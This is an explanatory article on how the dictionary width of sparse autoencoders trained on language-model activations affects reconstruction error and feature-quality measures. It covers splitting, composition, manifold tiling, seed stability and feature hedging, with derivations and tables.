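# How sparse autoencoder width affects feature quality: which measures improve, which worsen, and why

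## Sparse autoencoders, width and feature quality

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It represents each snapshot of the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from data. The number of entries in the dictionary is the SAE's width, which researchers choose before training. Published widths range from about two thousand to 34 million. A wider dictionary reproduces the model's state more accurately. It is harder to establish whether its individual entries also correspond better to distinct, recognisable properties of the text, and researchers who have measured this disagree.

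### From activation to latents

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Most of the SAEs discussed here work on the residual stream, the running list to which each layer adds its output. This list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. A model probably represents far more properties than that (that the text is French, say, or that a quotation is still open), so the properties have to share numbers, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning. A property that the model itself represents is usually called a feature, and a unit of the SAE is called a latent. Researchers hope that latents capture features, but there is no guarantee that they do.

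Write x for the activation and n for the width. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard design as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The first line is the encoder, which subtracts a learned offset from the activation. For each latent, it then takes a weighted sum of the resulting numbers and adds a bias. The ReLU function sets negative results to zero. The output, z, is a list of n values, most of them zero. A latent is active on a token, or fires, when its value is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent's column in the matrix W_dec is a direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, adds up the results and adds the offset back to get the reconstruction, x̂.

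Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the activation and the SAE's version of it. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant λ. Without some penalty of this kind, the SAE could spread every activation over hundreds of latents. The aim is to limit how many latents are nonzero, but the L1 penalty depends on how large their values are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it therefore favours smaller values even when exactly the same latents fire. With a single latent whose direction has length one and whose correct value is a, the SAE chooses the value z that minimises (a − z)² + λz. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so whenever the latent fires, its value is too small by λ/2.

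Gao and colleagues drop the L1 penalty, which removes the shrinkage, and train on reconstruction error alone. Their encoder uses a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to zero. This also makes widths easier to compare, because the average number of active latents per token, known as L0, equals k at any width. With an L1 penalty, L0 depends on λ in a way that researchers have to find by trial.

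The researcher chooses an SAE's width, which need not match the unknown number of features in the model. Width can also overstate how many latents are in use, because some stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own trials, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents.

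Researchers can judge the remaining latents with linear probes and ablation. A linear probe is a simple classifier, fit to labelled examples, that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off. If a probe that uses only one latent can tell positive reviews from negative ones, that latent tracks sentiment. Researchers use ablation to test what a latent does. They set its value to zero, run the rest of the model, and look at how the output changes.

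Precision and recall measure how well a description of a latent fits its behaviour. Suppose a sample of text contains the word "stop" 90 times. A latent fires on 20 tokens in the sample, and 18 of these are "stop" in "don't stop" or "can't stop". Someone describes the latent as "fires on the word stop". Precision is the share of the predicted tokens on which the latent fires, 18 out of 90, or 0.20. Recall is the share of the latent's firings that the description predicts, 18 out of 20, or 0.90. The precision is low because the description is much too broad, a problem that can't be seen from recall alone.

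### What reconstruction error can and cannot settle

Hold L0 fixed and widen the dictionary, and reconstruction error falls steadily. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and fitted the error, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation, with the formula

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,-0.50 + 0.26\log k - 0.017\log n - 0.042\log k \log n} + e^{\,-1.32 - 0.085\log k}$$

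Only the first term depends on n. For k = 32, it shrinks by about 11% each time the width doubles. The second term is about 0.20 at this k, and adding latents cannot bring the predicted error below that. The formula gives an error of roughly 0.51 at 16,384 latents and 0.42 at 131,072. The fit holds only while k is small compared with the dimension of the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial when k is close to that dimension.

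The same pattern appears in other layers and models, but the rate varies. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted the same kind of law to 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At the depth that Gao and colleagues had studied, the rate of improvement was close to theirs, but extra width helped less in the middle layers. These layer-by-layer rates are rougher than the single GPT-4 fit because most layers had SAEs of only two widths, and training budgets differed with width.

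The falling error does not mean that the latents are better, as an extreme case shows. An SAE could in principle be wide enough to have a separate latent for every activation the model could produce, each pointing exactly at its own activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, so no SAE could do better on accuracy or sparsity, the two things training rewards. But it would be a lookup table, because each latent would fire on only one activation and so could not pick out anything that different activations have in common. Gao and colleagues, in a footnote, call such an SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting". *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) concludes that the best width has to trade accuracy against latents coarse enough to be of interest.

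The problem with an infinitely wide SAE exists in milder form at ordinary widths. Specifying which 32 of 4,096 latents are active takes about 266 bits, while specifying 32 of 65,536 takes about 394. The wider SAE can therefore pass more information through the same number of active latents, and some of its gain in accuracy comes from this. Gao and colleagues therefore call it unfair to compare errors across widths, and feature quality has to be measured separately.

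### Two sweeps, two verdicts

Most of the evidence on width comes from two sets of SAEs that researchers trained for comparison. In the earlier one, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, three quarters of the way through the model, varying both the total number of latents (n) and the number active per token (k). They scored the SAEs in four ways. To measure downstream loss, they replaced the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. They also fitted probes to single latents on 61 binary classification tasks, and searched for short token patterns that would explain when a latent fires, scoring these for precision and recall. Finally, they ablated latents one by one to see whether the effect on the output was confined to a few words. They concluded that SAEs generally improve on these measures as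 the total number of latents grows.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) has the larger set, with over 200 SAEs at three widths (4k, 16k and 65k) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. The design is split evenly between layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. Its seven architectures include the plain ReLU design, TopK, and three variants that differ mainly in how they decide which latents stay active (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated). The other two are P-annealing, which alters the training penalty, and Matryoshka, which requires nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, which makes them easier to compare but gives each latent in a wide dictionary less to learn from.

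The benchmark has eight measures. Loss recovered and the automated interpretability score both generally rose with width. Loss recovered is close to the downstream loss of the earlier sweep, and the automated interpretability score is how accurately a language model predicts a latent's firing from a written description. Other scores, including the one for feature absorption, fell for most architectures. Feature absorption is a fault in which a general latent fails to fire on cases where a more specific latent fires instead. Karvonen and colleagues describe the scaling as "mixed across metrics". They base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B because the labelled concepts that several measures depend on are probably weak in a model as small as Pythia-160M.

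Such findings can change with the training method. In the first release of *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported comparatively little absorption in ReLU SAEs. After they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of the architectures tested. They attribute the earlier result to the many dead latents in the original SAEs.

Gao and colleagues found that larger autoencoders are generally better, while Karvonen and colleagues found that it depends on the measure. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the teams mostly measured different things. Both tested how well the model runs on the reconstruction, and both probed for known concepts. Beyond that, Gao and colleagues examined individual latents, testing whether each has a simple description and a narrow effect. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a concept has a latent, or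 a small group of latents, to itself. A dictionary that divides one concept among many narrow latents could do well on the tests of individual latents but badly on the tests of concepts.

That would reconcile the results, but the sweeps also differ in the model, the architectures and the amount of training. For their scaling fits, Gao and colleagues trained each SAE until its error stopped improving. On GPT-2 small, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the SAE's width to the power 0.6. By that rule, an SAE 16 times as wide needs about five times as much data, but SAEBench used the same amount for both. It is still unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the SAEs.

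### Two senses of "non-monotonic"

Researchers sometimes call the effect of width on feature quality non-monotonic, which can mean two different things. One is that some measures improve and others worsen as n grows, so the right width depends on what the SAE is for. The other is that a single measure improves up to some middle width and then declines, so there is a best width even for a user who cares only about that measure.

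The evidence that quality measures diverge as width changes is much stronger than the evidence that any of them peaks at a middle width. Karvonen and colleagues saw divergence in most of their architectures, and again when they scored Gemma Scope SAEs with widths from 16k to a million. Their own set has only three widths, so a peak could appear only at 16k, and each peak would rest on a single point. A single point is weak evidence because the measures are noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found no quality measure that comes close to reconstruction error for stability and clear separation between SAEs.

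Gao and colleagues found that two measures of feature quality peak as k, the number of active latents, increases. Probe scores on GPT-2 small improve and then worsen, and the effects of ablation become more narrowly confined until the trend reverses at k = 512. By then k is approaching the 768 numbers in the activation, and the SAE can do well by learning a few hundred directions that explain most of the variation and using them on nearly every token. Because these peaks result from changing sparsity rather than the width n, they are not evidence for an optimal width.

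One recent study did find a measure that was worst at a middle width. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, trained ReLU SAEs with 4K to 64K latents on three GPT-2 models and Llama 3.2 1B. They wanted to make a model forget facts about particular fictional authors by suppressing the relevant latents, which works best if those latents are inactive on text about other authors. So they took the 2,048 latents most specific to each author and measured the overlap between those active on that author and those active on the rest, where lower is better. In Llama the overlap rose from 0.909 at 4K to 0.953 at 16K, the worst of the five widths, and then fell to 0.739 at 64K. But 2,048 latents are half of the smallest dictionary and about 3% of the largest. When Hatua and colleagues counted all live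 latents instead, the overlap fell from 0.944 at 4K to 0.343 at 16K and no longer peaked at the middle width.

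## What a wider dictionary does with extra latents

Quality measures disagree about width partly because an SAE can use an extra latent in several ways. Researchers hope it will capture a feature that a narrower SAE missed, such as a particular chemical element. But it may also divide up a feature the narrower SAE already had, as when one latent for weekdays is replaced by separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. This is called feature splitting. In composition, latents for "blue" and "square" combine into a single latent for blue squares. Finally, some properties, such as the hue of a colour or the year of an event, vary continuously and occupy a curved region of activation space, called a feature manifold, instead of a single direction. An SAE can tile a manifold with many latents that each cover a small stretch.

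All of these lower the training loss. Suppose the model represents each day of the week with its own direction, and the seven directions lie close together. A single latent for all seven has to point in their average direction, so it reconstructs each day with a small error. Seven latents can each match one day exactly, and still only one has to be active on each token, so the error falls while L0 stays the same.

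Composition lowers the loss even when the combined properties are unrelated. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can represent every coloured shape with six latents, two of them active at a time, or with nine latents, one per combination, and only one active. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and have length one, the two separate latents have activations that sum to 2, while the combined latent needs only √2, or about 1.41, so the L1 penalty is 29% lower. In a TopK SAE, the combined latent frees one of the k active latents for something else. But thirty colours and thirty shapes need 60 separate latents or 900 combined ones, so composition on this scale is only practical in a wide dictionary.

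### Stitching two dictionaries together

To find out how much of what a wide SAE learns is missing from narrower ones, Leask and colleagues trained eight ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each twice as wide as the one before. They used the same L1 penalty and the same 300 million training tokens for all eight.

| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
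| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

They then moved latents from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching. Because the decoder adds up the latents' contributions, a latent can move with its encoder and decoder unchanged. (The two SAEs' offsets are so similar that it hardly matters which one the stitched SAE uses.) If adding a latent to the narrower SAE lowers the error, the latent has supplied information that the narrower SAE lacked. If the error rises, the narrower SAE probably had that information already, and the stitched SAE adds it twice.

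Leask and colleagues added each latent of the 1,536-wide SAE separately to the 768-wide SAE. Trying every combination of latents would have taken far too long, so they looked for a quick way to predict the result using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each latent in the wider SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one. Latents whose best match was below about 0.7 mostly lowered the error, and those above it mostly raised it. They call the first group novel latents and the second reconstruction latents, which re-express information that the narrower SAE already had.

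One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the narrower SAE has a similarity of only 0.35 and fires on words like "suggest" and "note". The narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher on inputs where the "make sure" latent fires than on other inputs. The wider SAE's error is also higher on those inputs, but only by 0.29.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the same experiments, Bussmann and Leask report that of the 1,536 latents in this pair's wider SAE, 657 (43%) were novel and 879 (57%) were reconstruction latents. Their overall figures for wider SAEs are about 35% and 65%. A wider SAE also has to represent what the narrower one did, so a majority of reconstruction latents doesn't mean that most of the added latents were redundant. If each of the 768 old latents has one counterpart in the wider SAE, those counterparts account for 768 of the 879,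 and only 111 of the additional latents would re-express old information.

The cut-off sorts latents imperfectly. Among the novel latents, 628 lowered the error and 29 raised it, but 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents also lowered it. This makes sense near the cut-off, because a latent with a similarity of 0.7 to its best match has only about half its squared length (0.7² = 0.49) along that match. The rule can also label a latent novel when it only combines old ones. A latent that combines two perpendicular latents in equal parts has a similarity of 0.707 to each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. With three equal parts, the similarity drops to 0.577, so the latent would count as novel. Few of the 657 novel latents can be of this kind, because nearly all of them lowered the error, but there could be more in wider dictionaries.

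Leask and colleagues had to lower the cut-off to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, so the shares are not comparable between models. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that whether two latents count as the same feature depends on whether one compares their decoder directions, firing patterns, effects on the output or written explanations. Decoder directions and firing patterns agree well in the narrowest GPT-2 pair, at least for latents whose directions are already fairly similar.

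Adding all 657 novel latents together cut the narrower SAE's error by almost 10%. The wider SAE's own error is 18% lower than the narrower one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. To get the rest, Leask and colleagues swapped latents instead of adding them. They linked each latent in the narrower SAE to every latent in the wider SAE whose similarity to it exceeded the cut-off, which produced small families. In some families, one latent from the narrower SAE was linked to several from the wider one, as feature splitting predicts. In others, one latent from the wider SAE was linked to several from the narrower one, which suggests composition. They then replaced the narrower SAE's latents in each family with the wider SAE's.

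The swaps almost always reduced L0, because the wider SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. Most swaps raised the error slightly on their own, but over the whole sequence, after the novel latents had been added, the error fell on average. By alternating the two steps, Leask and colleagues could move gradually from the 768-wide SAE to the 12,288-wide one.

Splitting is easier to see when the SAEs differ more in width. The 768-wide SAE has a single weekday latent, while the 49,152-wide SAE has one for each day and a few that fire on several days. In a discussion below the post, Bussmann and Leask say that the old weekday direction is close to the average of the new ones.

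### Breaking latents into parts

Leask and colleagues tested for composition more directly with what they call a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. It rewrites each direction as a sum of a few more basic ones, called meta-latents. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of their second-widest GPT-2 SAE. About four meta-latents were active for each direction.

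The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Other latents broke down less neatly. The one for the Android operating system had meta-latents for mobile phones and operating systems, but also one for Californian cities.

On average, the parts captured a good deal of each latent's meaning. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the decompositions became only slightly less accurate.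 They conclude that latents in wide SAEs are often compositions of latents found in narrower ones.

The experiment shows that many latents have parts in common, but it can't establish whether the SAE or the model put those parts together. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the unexplained 45% could contain whatever is specific to Einstein. If the model has its own Einstein feature, and that feature lies near its features for scientists and Germany, its direction would break down in much the same way even though the SAE had composed nothing. With only 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 directions, the meta-SAE also has to rely on whatever the directions share.

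### Many latents on one manifold

In splitting and composition, the number of distinct cases limits the number of useful latents, but a manifold may have no such limit. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) first trained ReLU SAEs on the simplest example, points around a circle. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reach every point. But the loss kept falling slightly as they added more, up to several dozen, because each latent could specialise in a shorter arc and fire less often.

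These small gains can outweigh the discovery of a new feature. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features do not interfere. The total loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = n$$

where p_i is the share of tokens on which feature i is present, n_i is the number of latents devoted to it, and L_i is the loss that remains with that many latents. The next latent does most good wherever the feature's frequency multiplied by the improvement is largest. Imagine a manifold that is present on 10% of tokens and already has a thousand latents, so that one more improves the loss by only 0.001 each time. The saving is 0.0001 per token. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens and has no latent yet might offer an improvement of 0.9 each time, but this saves only 0.000009 per token. The manifold therefore gets the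 latent.

If every feature were a single direction, one latent would be enough for each, and n latents would capture the n most common features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions. The SAE captured only 3 million features, because nearly all the remaining latents went to the manifold.

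The simulation assumes that the loss on the manifold keeps falling slowly as latents are added. Whether it does depends on the manifold's shape. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres, the loss on the higher-dimensional ones kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, as would happen if a feature could vary in strength, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They consider this second case more realistic and probably the best argument that manifolds do little harm in practice.

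Michaud and colleagues also looked for pile-ups in real SAEs. If thousands of latents share a low-dimensional manifold, many must point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. In Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few did. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity to a neighbour exceeded 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, which had 262,000 latents, all of those latents were dead. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE they trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, although these may be plain duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to prevent. The check can also miss some pile-ups. For example, 24 latents spaced evenly around a circle are 15 degrees apart, so neighbours have a similarity of 0.966, just below the 0.97 threshold.

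Tiling occurs on this smaller scale. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of five architectures on Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they represent continuous or cyclical concepts, including years, colours and days of the week. For each concept, they picked latents one at a time, always adding the one that explained most of what was left. The number they needed was well above the manifold's dimension. For years, some latents fired on every year with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. These results are averaged over many SAEs, so they show that real SAEs spread a manifold over more latents than necessary, but not that the problem grows with width. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds ever take up most of a real dictionary.

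### Overlap between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that two wide SAEs trained separately on the same model agree less than two narrow ones. If extra latents mostly captured missing features, the wide SAEs should agree more, because both would be closer to a complete list. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then paired up the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

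With 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The share fell when Paulo and Belrose widened the dictionary or raised k. Their research group, EleutherAI, reported in an earlier post on this work that at 131,000 latents, more than 30% had no consistent partner even without the 0.7 requirement. Two SAEs of about that width for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents by the full definition, but the change of model may explain part of that drop.

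The overlap between SAEs also depends on their architecture. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found a match above 0.7 for 94% of latents. Their criterion was looser, since it used only decoder directions and let several latents share a match. Their SAEs also had an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with this penalty overlap more than TopK SAEs.

A larger study found a less regular effect of width. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained TopK SAEs from many seeds on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. When width increased from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the stable share fell in seven of the nine layers. It fell from 68% to 51% in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, but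 rose from 42% to 63% in layer 4 of Pythia-160M. The unstable share rose in five layers and fell in four. Some of the decline in agreement may also come from too little training. Both teams found that longer training makes runs agree more, and a wider dictionary probably needs more training.

It is less clear what the unshared latents are. The model may have more rare features than either SAE has room for, so that each run captures a different selection. In support of this, Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fire least often tend to have no counterpart in other runs. Some unshared latents have a clear meaning. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its firing from that description with 87% accuracy. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

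Different runs may also divide the same region of activation space in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents collectively occupy much the same region in every run, although their individual directions change. They reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. Latents can cover a plane in many almost equally good ways, and the initial weights determine which one an SAE learns. Bhalla and colleagues give the same explanation for real manifolds. This explanation and the earlier one could each be true of different latents, but only the earlier one implies that a wider dictionary would eventually make the runs agree.

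### What lower error leaves open

An extra latent lowers reconstruction error whether it captures a missing feature, splits an existing one, combines two or covers more of a manifold, but a measure of feature quality may improve only when the latent captures a missing feature. For example, a test might check whether any single latent can identify the names of the days of the week. An SAE with one latent for all seven days passes. A wider SAE with a separate latent for each day has lower reconstruction error, but if the days are equally common, its best latent detects only a seventh of the occurrences. Combining features has a similar effect, since a latent for blue squares misses blue circles and blue triangles. Even if the wider SAE still has a general latent for days of the week, feature absorption can make that latent miss some of the days.

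The wider SAE would do better on the same test if the narrower one had no weekday latent. So the result depends on which concepts the test includes and whether the narrower SAE already had latents for them. This may be why Leask and colleagues found that the effect of width on single-latent probes varied between datasets.

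## Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

A feature without its own latent can still distort an SAE's existing latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that if the missing feature tends to occur together with one that the SAE represents, training mixes some of the missing feature into the existing latent. They call this feature hedging. For example, a narrow SAE might have a latent for city names but none for Paris. The city latent's direction would then point slightly towards Paris, so using it to steer the model towards cities in general would also steer it slightly towards Paris.

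Hedging occurs when the SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, and the missing features are correlated with the ones it represents. Chanin and colleagues think both conditions almost certainly hold for language models, because even very wide SAEs seem to miss features and nearly every feature is correlated with another. A wider dictionary leaves fewer features without a latent, so extra width should reduce hedging.

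### One latent and two features

The smallest case is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model represents a parent feature ("city") and a child feature ("Paris") that occurs only when the parent does. Their directions, f₁ and f₂, are perpendicular and have length one. The parent occurs alone on a share p₁ of tokens and together with the child on a share p₁₂. On all other tokens the activation is zero. The SAE has a single latent. As an illustration, leave out the biases and the L1 penalty, and let the encoder and decoder share one direction of length one:

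$$d = \cos t\, f_1 + \sin t\, f_2$$

Here t is the angle by which the latent tilts from the parent towards the child. At 0° the latent represents the parent alone, and at 45° it represents both equally.

The reconstruction is the part of the activation that lies along d, and the error is the squared length of the rest. This is sin² t when the parent occurs alone and 1 − sin 2t when both features occur, so the average error is

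$$E(t) = p_1 \sin^2 t + p_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2t)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best angle:

$$\tan 2t = \frac{2p_{12}}{p_1}$$

If p₁ = 0.2 and p₁₂ = 0.05, the parent occurs on a quarter of tokens and the child on a fifth of those. The best angle t is 13.3°, and tan t is about 0.24, so the latent contains about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. Compared with a pure parent latent, this latent raises the error on tokens with the parent alone from 0 to 0.053 but lowers the error on tokens with both features from 1 to 0.553. The average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038, even though tokens with the parent alone are four times as common as tokens with both.

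When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data with these frequencies, the child's share was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder. Their SAE had biases and an L1 penalty, so the derivation only approximates their setup.

Tilting the latent toward the child can reduce the total error because the error is squared. For a small angle t in radians, tilting adds about p₁t² to the error on tokens with the parent alone and removes about 2p₁₂t on tokens with both. Halving the angle cuts the increase to a quarter but only halves the reduction, so some tilt lowers the total error however rare the child is. If the child usually accompanies the parent, with p₁ = 0.1 and p₁₂ = 0.3, the best angle is 40° and the latent is close to an equal mixture of the two features.

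An earlier post on this work, also titled *Feature Hedging*, gives an equivalent formula and tests the unsquared length of the error as the loss. With p₁ = 0.35 and p₁₂ = 0.2, the pure parent latent was best under this loss. The team then trained on squared error first and switched to the unsquared length later. This removed hedging in small artificial examples, except when correlations were strong or the parent never occurred alone. On SAEs trained on a real language model, it made no noticeable difference to reconstruction or benchmark scores. The team took this to mean that hedging in real models is probably either too severe for the method to remove or too slight to notice.

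### Other kinds of correlation

Hedging can also occur between features that aren't parent and child. Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on four kinds of feature pairs. In each, the latent mainly tracked one feature, which occurred on a quarter of tokens, and the other feature had no latent.

| Relationship | Missing feature's frequency when the tracked one is present | Its frequency when the tracked one is absent | What the latent learned | Does a strong L1 penalty help? |
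|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.20 | The tracked feature alone | Not needed |
| Parent and child | 0.20 | 0 | Some of the missing feature mixed in | No |
| Positively correlated | 0.20 | 0.10 | Some of the missing feature mixed in | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Anti-correlated | 0.10 | 0.20 | Some of the missing feature subtracted | No |

The signs follow from a rough calculation. Suppose the latent fires with a value of 1 exactly when the tracked feature is present. The decoder's offset, which the SAE adds on every token, can match the missing feature's frequency when the tracked feature is absent. The latent then adds only the difference between the two frequencies in the table, which is zero for independent features, 0.20 for parent and child, 0.10 for positive correlation and −0.10 for anti-correlation. The amounts in a trained SAE will differ because its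 encoder tilts as well. In the independent case, Chanin and colleagues found the missing feature in the offset at a strength of 0.2.

An L1 penalty reduces hedging only if mixing features makes the latent fire more often. When the features are positively correlated, the missing one sometimes occurs alone. A latent that contains some of it fires on those tokens too, and the penalty discourages this extra firing. In the toy SAE, hedging disappeared with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 but not with 0.001. A child feature never occurs without its parent, so mixing it in causes no extra firing and only slightly raises the latent's value when both are present. In the derivation above, a small tilt adds about λp₁₂t to the penalty but reduces the error by 2p₁₂t, so it lowers the total loss whenever λ is below 2. Once λ exceeds 1, however, that one-latent SAE has a lower loss with its latent always off.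 Subtracting an anti-correlated feature also causes no extra firing, so the penalty does not prevent that either.

With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features exactly, whether they were positively correlated or anti-correlated, even with the weak penalty. The hedging therefore came from having too few latents.

Having too few *active* latents causes similar mixing. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 correlated features, about 11 of them present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly, but when they lowered L0 to 5, every latent became a mixture. The mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the correct features and the same L0, so training moves away from the correct features when L0 is too low. They argue that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0, and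 that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together. Widening the dictionary while holding L0 at a low value could leave much of this mixing in place.

### Measuring hedging in a language model

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so researchers can't check directly what a latent has mixed in. Chanin and colleagues instead add latents to a trained SAE and observe how the old ones change. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the old latent should lose that part, and its direction should change along the new latent's direction.

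They start with an SAE of n latents, add 64 new ones and continue training. They also continue training a copy without the additions on the same text, so that any difference comes from the new latents. For each old latent i, they subtract its decoder direction in the copy from its direction in the enlarged SAE, which gives a change δᵢ. They then measure how much of this change lies within the space spanned by the 64 new directions. Some of it would do so by chance, so they subtract the result for 64 random directions. The hedging degree is the average over all the old latents:

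$$h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|P_{new}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{rand}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

P_new and P_rand project the change onto the new space and the random space, respectively. A value of the measure above zero indicates hedging. The measure uses decoder directions because feature absorption should change a general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens before adding latents and another 250 million afterwards. Hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it fell steeply as width grew, but it was still above zero at 65,536. Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 had a much smaller effect, although very sparse BatchTopK SAEs hedged somewhat more. BatchTopK SAEs also appeared to hedge more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because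 the penalty discourages some mixing of positively correlated features.

The post reports a similar experiment on much narrower SAEs, which started with 64 latents and grew by 64 at a time to 512. Every width received 600 million tokens of training in total. Between 40% and 50% of the change in the old latents lay along the new ones, compared with about 2% for random directions. This share fell as the SAE grew.

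Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an 8,192-latent SAE, and it came to fire on links to CSS files (the style sheets that control a web page's appearance). The existing latent whose component in the new latent's direction shrank the most fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. Since "rel" is also used to link to other kinds of file, the existing latent seems to have represented a parent feature, "rel", with part of its child feature, CSS links, mixed in.

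These results support the claim that hedging declines with width, but the size of the decline is harder to interpret. Adding 64 latents enlarges a 128-latent dictionary by half and a 65,536-latent one by 0.1%. If each new latent changed ten old ones, at most 640 latents in the larger dictionary would change, or about 1%, while nearly all could change in the smaller one. Hedging degree averages over every old latent, so it would fall as width grows even if the affected latents were just as badly mixed. It also excludes mixing with features that the 64 new latents do not capture. Chanin and colleagues found that hedging degree at a width of 8,192 kept rising until they had added about 250 latents.

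The measure also can't show that the mixing was a mistake. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a model may itself merge correlated features, in which case a latent that merges them describes the model correctly. Similarly, a general latent for days of the week might move away from Monday once Monday had its own latent. The measure would count this as hedging, even though the old latent was a reasonable summary of all seven days.

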